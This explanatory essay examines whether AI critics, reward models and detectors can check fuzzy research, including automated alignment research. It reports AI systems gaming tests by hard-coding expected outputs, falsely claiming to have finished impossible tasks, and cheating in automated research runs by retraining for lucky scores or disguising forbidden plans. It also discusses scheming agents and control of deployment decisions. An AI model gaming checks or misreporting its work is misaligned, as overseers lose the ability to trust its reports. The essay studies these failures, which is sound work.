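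Even a Lean proof may not show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the new results. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had found a related mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution that differs from the one in the paper.

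A developer could still use the release for a rehearsal in which critics and experts judge the manuscripts without seeing the Lean proofs, and then count how often they rejected confirmed results. Measuring wrong acceptances requires proofs known to be false. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, so a few such proofs are available. However, their errors have already been noticed, so they are probably easier to find than the ones that remain.

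### Would the findings hold for research arguments?

Some findings from mathematics and code probably carry over to fuzzier work. The training algorithm receives only scores, so it reinforces an overrated philosophical argument just as it does an overrated proof. Some of the critics' weaknesses also have little to do with the subject. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a critic gave credit to stock phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and training continued until 94% of the generator's outputs were "Thought Process:". That weakness would probably appear in philosophy too. In the medical and scientific runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the critics' errors fell into the same three types in nearly the same proportions.

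Some methods, such as rewriting outputs to change their form, also need no answer key, so a developer can apply them directly to arguments. When researchers trained a generator against a critic that scored each step of mathematical solutions, 43% of the gain in score disappeared after they rephrased the solutions. The same test on research arguments would reveal this kind of dependence on wording, whatever the rates in mathematics.

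On the other hand, fuzzy tasks have no agreed standard for when a critic has wrongly accepted something. Hours of discussion did not resolve three of the disagreements among Cooper and colleagues' raters. If a critic approves an argument that experts still disagree about after such discussion, it is unclear whether a detector that doesn't flag the approval has succeeded or failed.

A critic may also make many small errors when judging an argument. One false step ruins a proof, and a reader can point to it. A research argument might depend on ten judgements, such as whether an analogy holds or an objection can be answered. Suppose each judgement is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, but the critic puts each at 95%. If the conclusion needs all ten to be right, it is 35% likely to hold, but the critic would put it at 60%. Few experts would object to any one of the critic's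 ten estimates, and checking its objections one at a time, as Shao and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem.

Testing a detector on tasks with a correctness check also measures only what the check covers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. That criticism could hold even if the proofs are correct. A detector's success at predicting Lean's verdicts would therefore not show that it can judge originality, which matters a great deal in research.

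Finally, a generator may cheat more often when honest work is not reliably rewarded. Gabor and colleagues included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected outputs into its program on four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the clearly specified problems. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were three of nine and 2.1%. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. A generator of research arguments may often be in the same position, because its critic may fail to recognise a good argument.

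Training on several subjects at once could widen this difference. A generator could learn to write careful proofs because a checker rejects careless ones, but weak, persuasive arguments because the critic accepts them. It could learn this without being able to detect when it was being checked. The generator would then behave well in a rehearsal in mathematics, which would reveal nothing about its arguments.

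### An experiment that could decide

To test whether detection carries over, researchers could train generators on mathematics and on research arguments, using several critics of varying strength in each field. They would tune the detector only on the mathematics runs, then apply it unchanged to new runs in both fields. They would use an answer key to identify exploited runs in mathematics and panels of experts to identify them in research arguments. Similar detection and false alarm rates in both fields would be evidence that detection carries over. With about 20 exploited runs in each field, they would have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in detection from 90% in mathematics to 50% in research arguments.

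They should also train some generators on both subjects together, with an answer key for the mathematics and a flawed critic for the arguments. If exploitation appeared only in the arguments, good behaviour on checked tasks would be little evidence of good behaviour on unchecked ones.

Expert time is the obstacle. The earlier audit example required 172 arguments for one training run. If one expert spends 10 minutes on each argument, auditing a run takes about 29 hours, and auditing 20 exploited and 20 clean runs takes roughly 1,150 hours. If three experts each spend 45 minutes on every argument, those 40 runs take more than 15,000 hours of expert time.

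The generator might also fool the experts, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study fooled their evaluators. Researchers could test this first on ordinary-language proofs by training a generator against a flawed critic, asking experts to mark its proofs, and comparing their marks with formal checks of the same proofs. If the experts missed much of the exploitation in these proofs, their verdicts on research arguments would not be reliable enough to decide the larger experiment.

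## How far do these checks work on alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and a leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Some of this work is as easy to check as code. But someone also has to judge what the results imply about a more capable model, and no test suite or proof checker can do that. If training rewards agents for research that only looks convincing, developers could deploy a dangerous model believing it is safe.

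### How convincing research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps study its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the research agents are not scheming, the plan could fail because of errors that nobody notices.

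Their argument starts from the difficulty of measuring alignment. Researchers can test whether a new model is more capable by running it on a benchmark, but they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Alignment researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models they have trained to misbehave, and probes for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what the results imply about a model in real use, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be systematically wrong on this task, among others.

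Scientists have often misjudged evidence and recovered. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and Einstein's relativity led them to abandon it. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until a misaligned model is deployed.

Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose the agents' reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training removes 70 of those 80 but none of the 20 that reviewers miss. The reports improve, but by less than it appears to reviewers. The errors they find fall eightfold, from 80 to 10, while the total falls only about threefold, from 100 to 30. Reviewers would miss two-thirds of the errors that remain. If a hidden error makes an argument more persuasive,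 training could also add more of them.

Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to repeat a mistake across many papers, and reviewers with too many papers to read will read each one faster. If agents also design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that optimises against it. Eventually, some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

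The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often errors escape review. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Those figures show that recent models misreport their work, but they include only cases that somebody caught. Human research contains hidden errors too, and we still lack the comparison that matters, between hidden errors in human and automated alignment research.

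### When the results are right and the conclusion is wrong

A paper can be wrong because its author reads too much into an honesty test. But a safety assessment can also fail because someone combines papers badly, even if every paper is correct and suitably cautious. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

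Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is half as likely to come from a scheming agent as from a safe one. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. After *n* papers,

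odds of scheming = starting odds × (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1).

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, a developer who overlooks the shared theory underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. More papers of the same kind hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 2.4% until someone tests the theory itself or finds evidence that doesn't depend on it. Auditing the ten papers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

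Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals. Others are harder to spot, and a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relies on agents being unable to do so fails at once. A developer could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then be relying on that agent's judgement.

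### Training agents for work that is hard to grade

If human approval is a poor guide to correctness, developers could instead train agents for this work on a related task that is easier to grade and hope that the skill transfers. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. A developer also can't confirm that the skill transferred without either a way to grade the harder task or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about differences between training and real use, because a developer can keep training on new data after deployment.

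The other approach, scalable oversight, helps people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided, often by splitting it into smaller questions. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides, and a person may only have to judge the point that decides the outcome. Splitting a task helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but some will still be fuzzy. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model implies about the next agent.

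After judging the parts of a claim separately, a person also has to combine those judgments. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so a person who has judged the steps knows whether the claim follows. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers above, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that does this satisfactorily.

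In some proposed experiments, someone already knows the truth. Non-experts could try to judge work that experts can already grade, or agents could tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. In another proposal, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with an agent's help. This extends the method of planting flaws from single arguments to a whole body of research, but the planted errors may still differ from those that training produces.

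### A decisive test that may be unsafe

In most fields, the best check on a disputed judgement is to act on it and see what happens. Si and colleagues did this when they had researchers carry out ideas that experts had rated. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct such feedback is and how safe it is. For example, giving an untested drug to patients shows directly how it affects people but may kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but its result may not carry over to people.

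A company that wants more productive models can begin with benchmarks and move towards measures closer to profit, accepting more financial and legal risk as it goes. Alignment may have no such intermediate measures. The most direct test of whether a superintelligence is safe would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. Safer alternatives include asking people whether the research looks good, but agents can learn to exploit that kind of approval.

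Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. If they can't, agents could speed up capabilities work much more than alignment work, and alignment could come too late even if the problem is solvable.

### Grounds for optimism

Carlsmith points out that people judge research by the process that produced it as well as by reading it. A reader may trust a string theory textbook partly because physicists wrote it, and a researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right. For an AI agent, similar evidence could come from its behaviour on tasks that people can grade and from examining its internals. This evidence becomes more important as the agent's outputs get harder to judge.

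Critic exploitation makes this evidence harder to interpret, because good behaviour on tasks people can grade may not extend to tasks they can't. A developer who wants to rely on the process therefore has to know what each part of training rewarded.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about empirical alignment research, where experiments can test a claim much as they do in biology or physics. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which he defines as research that people have to check mostly by thinking and arguing. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts about the distant future do count, as do many alignment strategies and accounts of how an AI might become dangerous. Disagreements in these areas often persist.

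Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the checks on everything else. Agents could run many experiments on ways to oversee models, read their internals and detect scheming. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce agents as good as the best human alignment researchers without requiring major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that the safety case for those agents would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues also consider that step unavoidable. They and Carlsmith seem to disagree mainly about whether people can do it well enough with modest help.

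Leike (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Because alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand that model's work. He also reports that fairly simple training changes made Anthropic's models behave much better during 2025, according to automated audits and other evidence.

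Leike notes that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. In other areas, he suggests they could write a rubric, optimise agents against it, and refine it until it is hard enough to exploit. If agents are poor at judging which ideas are promising, researchers could let them try many, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments. But he says Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its work on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025.

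The rubric plan may be harder than it sounds. Wahi's four rewrites of a rubric didn't improve his critic's agreement with the reference scores, and the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study left out much of what makes an answer good. Refining a rubric removes the exploits that researchers notice, so the rubric may seem secure because the remaining exploits are hard to see. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results, but not against errors in the assumptions that every repetition shares.

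Leike also says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But a researcher can choose a bad definition of deception in minutes and invalidate months of experiments, so time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter. Bowkis and colleagues note that even tasks that look well defined involve such choices. In an automated search for misbehaviour, for example, an agent has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A reader who replied to Leike's post adds that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and a field staffed by copies of one model would lose much of that protection.

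### Agents that improved ten benchmark scores

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the kind of empirical work that Carlsmith and Leike hope to automate. The study came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their results.

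| Target failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
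| Deception (stating known falsehoods under pressure) | MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on the GDPR |
| Reward hacking | Tests of reward seeking and rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics |
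| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ |

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The three to five scores for each failure were combined with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This discourages agents from exploiting one easy benchmark.

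For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as one would expect if they had exploited quirks of that benchmark. Using several different benchmarks and keeping another hidden therefore seems a good defence against this kind of exploitation.

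The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was not a fully independent test of the chosen method. They did not use Petri, an automated audit that invents new scenarios over multi-turn conversations, to make that choice. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods beat the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged those audits, and the agents ran on another Claude model, so the two may miss the same problems. Some of the benchmarks also use language models as judges.

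In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is a proxy score and weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiment.

Chen and colleagues searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers didn't report any of the 39 as a method. But the search may have missed some cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed their suspicious records.

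### Lost capability and the human comparison

An agent could make a model safer by making it less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this rule let through most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

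Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but each drop was small enough to pass its check. If none of the methods had done any harm, the chance of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in 1,000. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same prompts and only five target models, but the pattern still suggests real harm that the separate checks missed.

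Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again.

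The number of attempts also matters. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, whereas researchers proposed only about four ideas for each failure. If every method and idea were a random draw from the same pool, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97% of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. The result shows that agents can cheaply search through many ideas and find good ones, but not that a typical agent's idea is better than a typical researcher's.

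Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. People had already decided what counted as deception, how to test for it and which test to hold out. Those decisions are much of the conceptual work, and the agents never had to make them. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that such decisions are the bottleneck. He thinks AI can suggest precise versions of a vague concern but can't yet replace human judgement about whether they capture the right concern.

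### A ten-page argument about deception

An invented case shows how the checks would divide up the work. Suppose an agent trained against a critic writes a ten-page argument that a training method removes deceptive behaviour. The method teaches a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. (For the deception benchmarks, the best human idea and the agents' best method in Chen and colleagues' study both took this approach.)

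| Pages | What the argument claims | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Deception means contradicting, under pressure, what the model says when asked neutrally | A panel of critics |
| 3–4 | Six earlier papers explain why the method should work | Expert labels |
| 5–6 | Deceptive answers fell from 200 in 500 to 20 in 500 | An experiment |
| 7 | A probe finds fewer signs of deception inside the model | An experiment |
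| 8–9 | The results will carry over to a more capable model working unsupervised | Partly an experiment, mostly judgement |
| 10 | The chance of serious deception in real use is below 1% | Judgement |

Experts can read the six papers to label the claims on pages 3 and 4 as right or wrong, and can check the statistics on pages 5 and 6. Experts who have worked on the same question, like the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study, would be especially likely to notice a conclusion that goes beyond the results.

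A panel of critics that played no part in training could point out that this definition counts a model as honest even if it gives the same false answer in both settings or misleads people with true statements. An objection like this is valuable because an expert can check it in minutes. If no critic objects, that is much weaker evidence for the definition than such an objection is against it, even if the critics score well on tests of conceptual argument such as LMCA.

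The training record might also show how the agent arrived at its definition. Suppose the agent counted misleading hints and omissions as deception in its early arguments, but counted only direct contradictions in later ones. The narrower definition would make the method look more successful, so training with the critic may have taught the agent to choose definitions that are easy to satisfy.

Researchers can test the claims on pages 5 to 7 by repeating the experiment with new prompts. If they find no deceptive answers to 300 random prompts, the rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%. They can also train several models to deceive in different ways, apply the method without telling the people who run it which models are deceptive, and count how often the deception survives. They can use the same models to check whether the probe detects deception or only a change in style.

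Experiments can support pages 8 and 9 up to a point, for example by applying the method to larger models and longer tasks. They can't show how a more capable model would behave if it could tell a test from real use and had a lot to gain from deception. Someone has to judge whether the deception in the experiments is similar enough to the deception that matters.

Suppose the tests put the chance of serious deception at 1% if the definition is adequate, and two experts agree that it would be 50% if the definition misses an important kind. One expert puts the chance of such a gap at 2%, the other at 20%:

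- 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 2%
- 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 50% ≈ 11%

Even if further tests reduced the 1% to zero, the two estimates would fall only to 1% and 10%. The experts disagree about something the tests don't measure, and they can't find out who is right without taking the risk that the argument is supposed to rule out. An agent that has learned to write persuasively could change the decision most by making the definition seem complete, so a developer should get the experts' estimates before showing them the agent's case for the definition.
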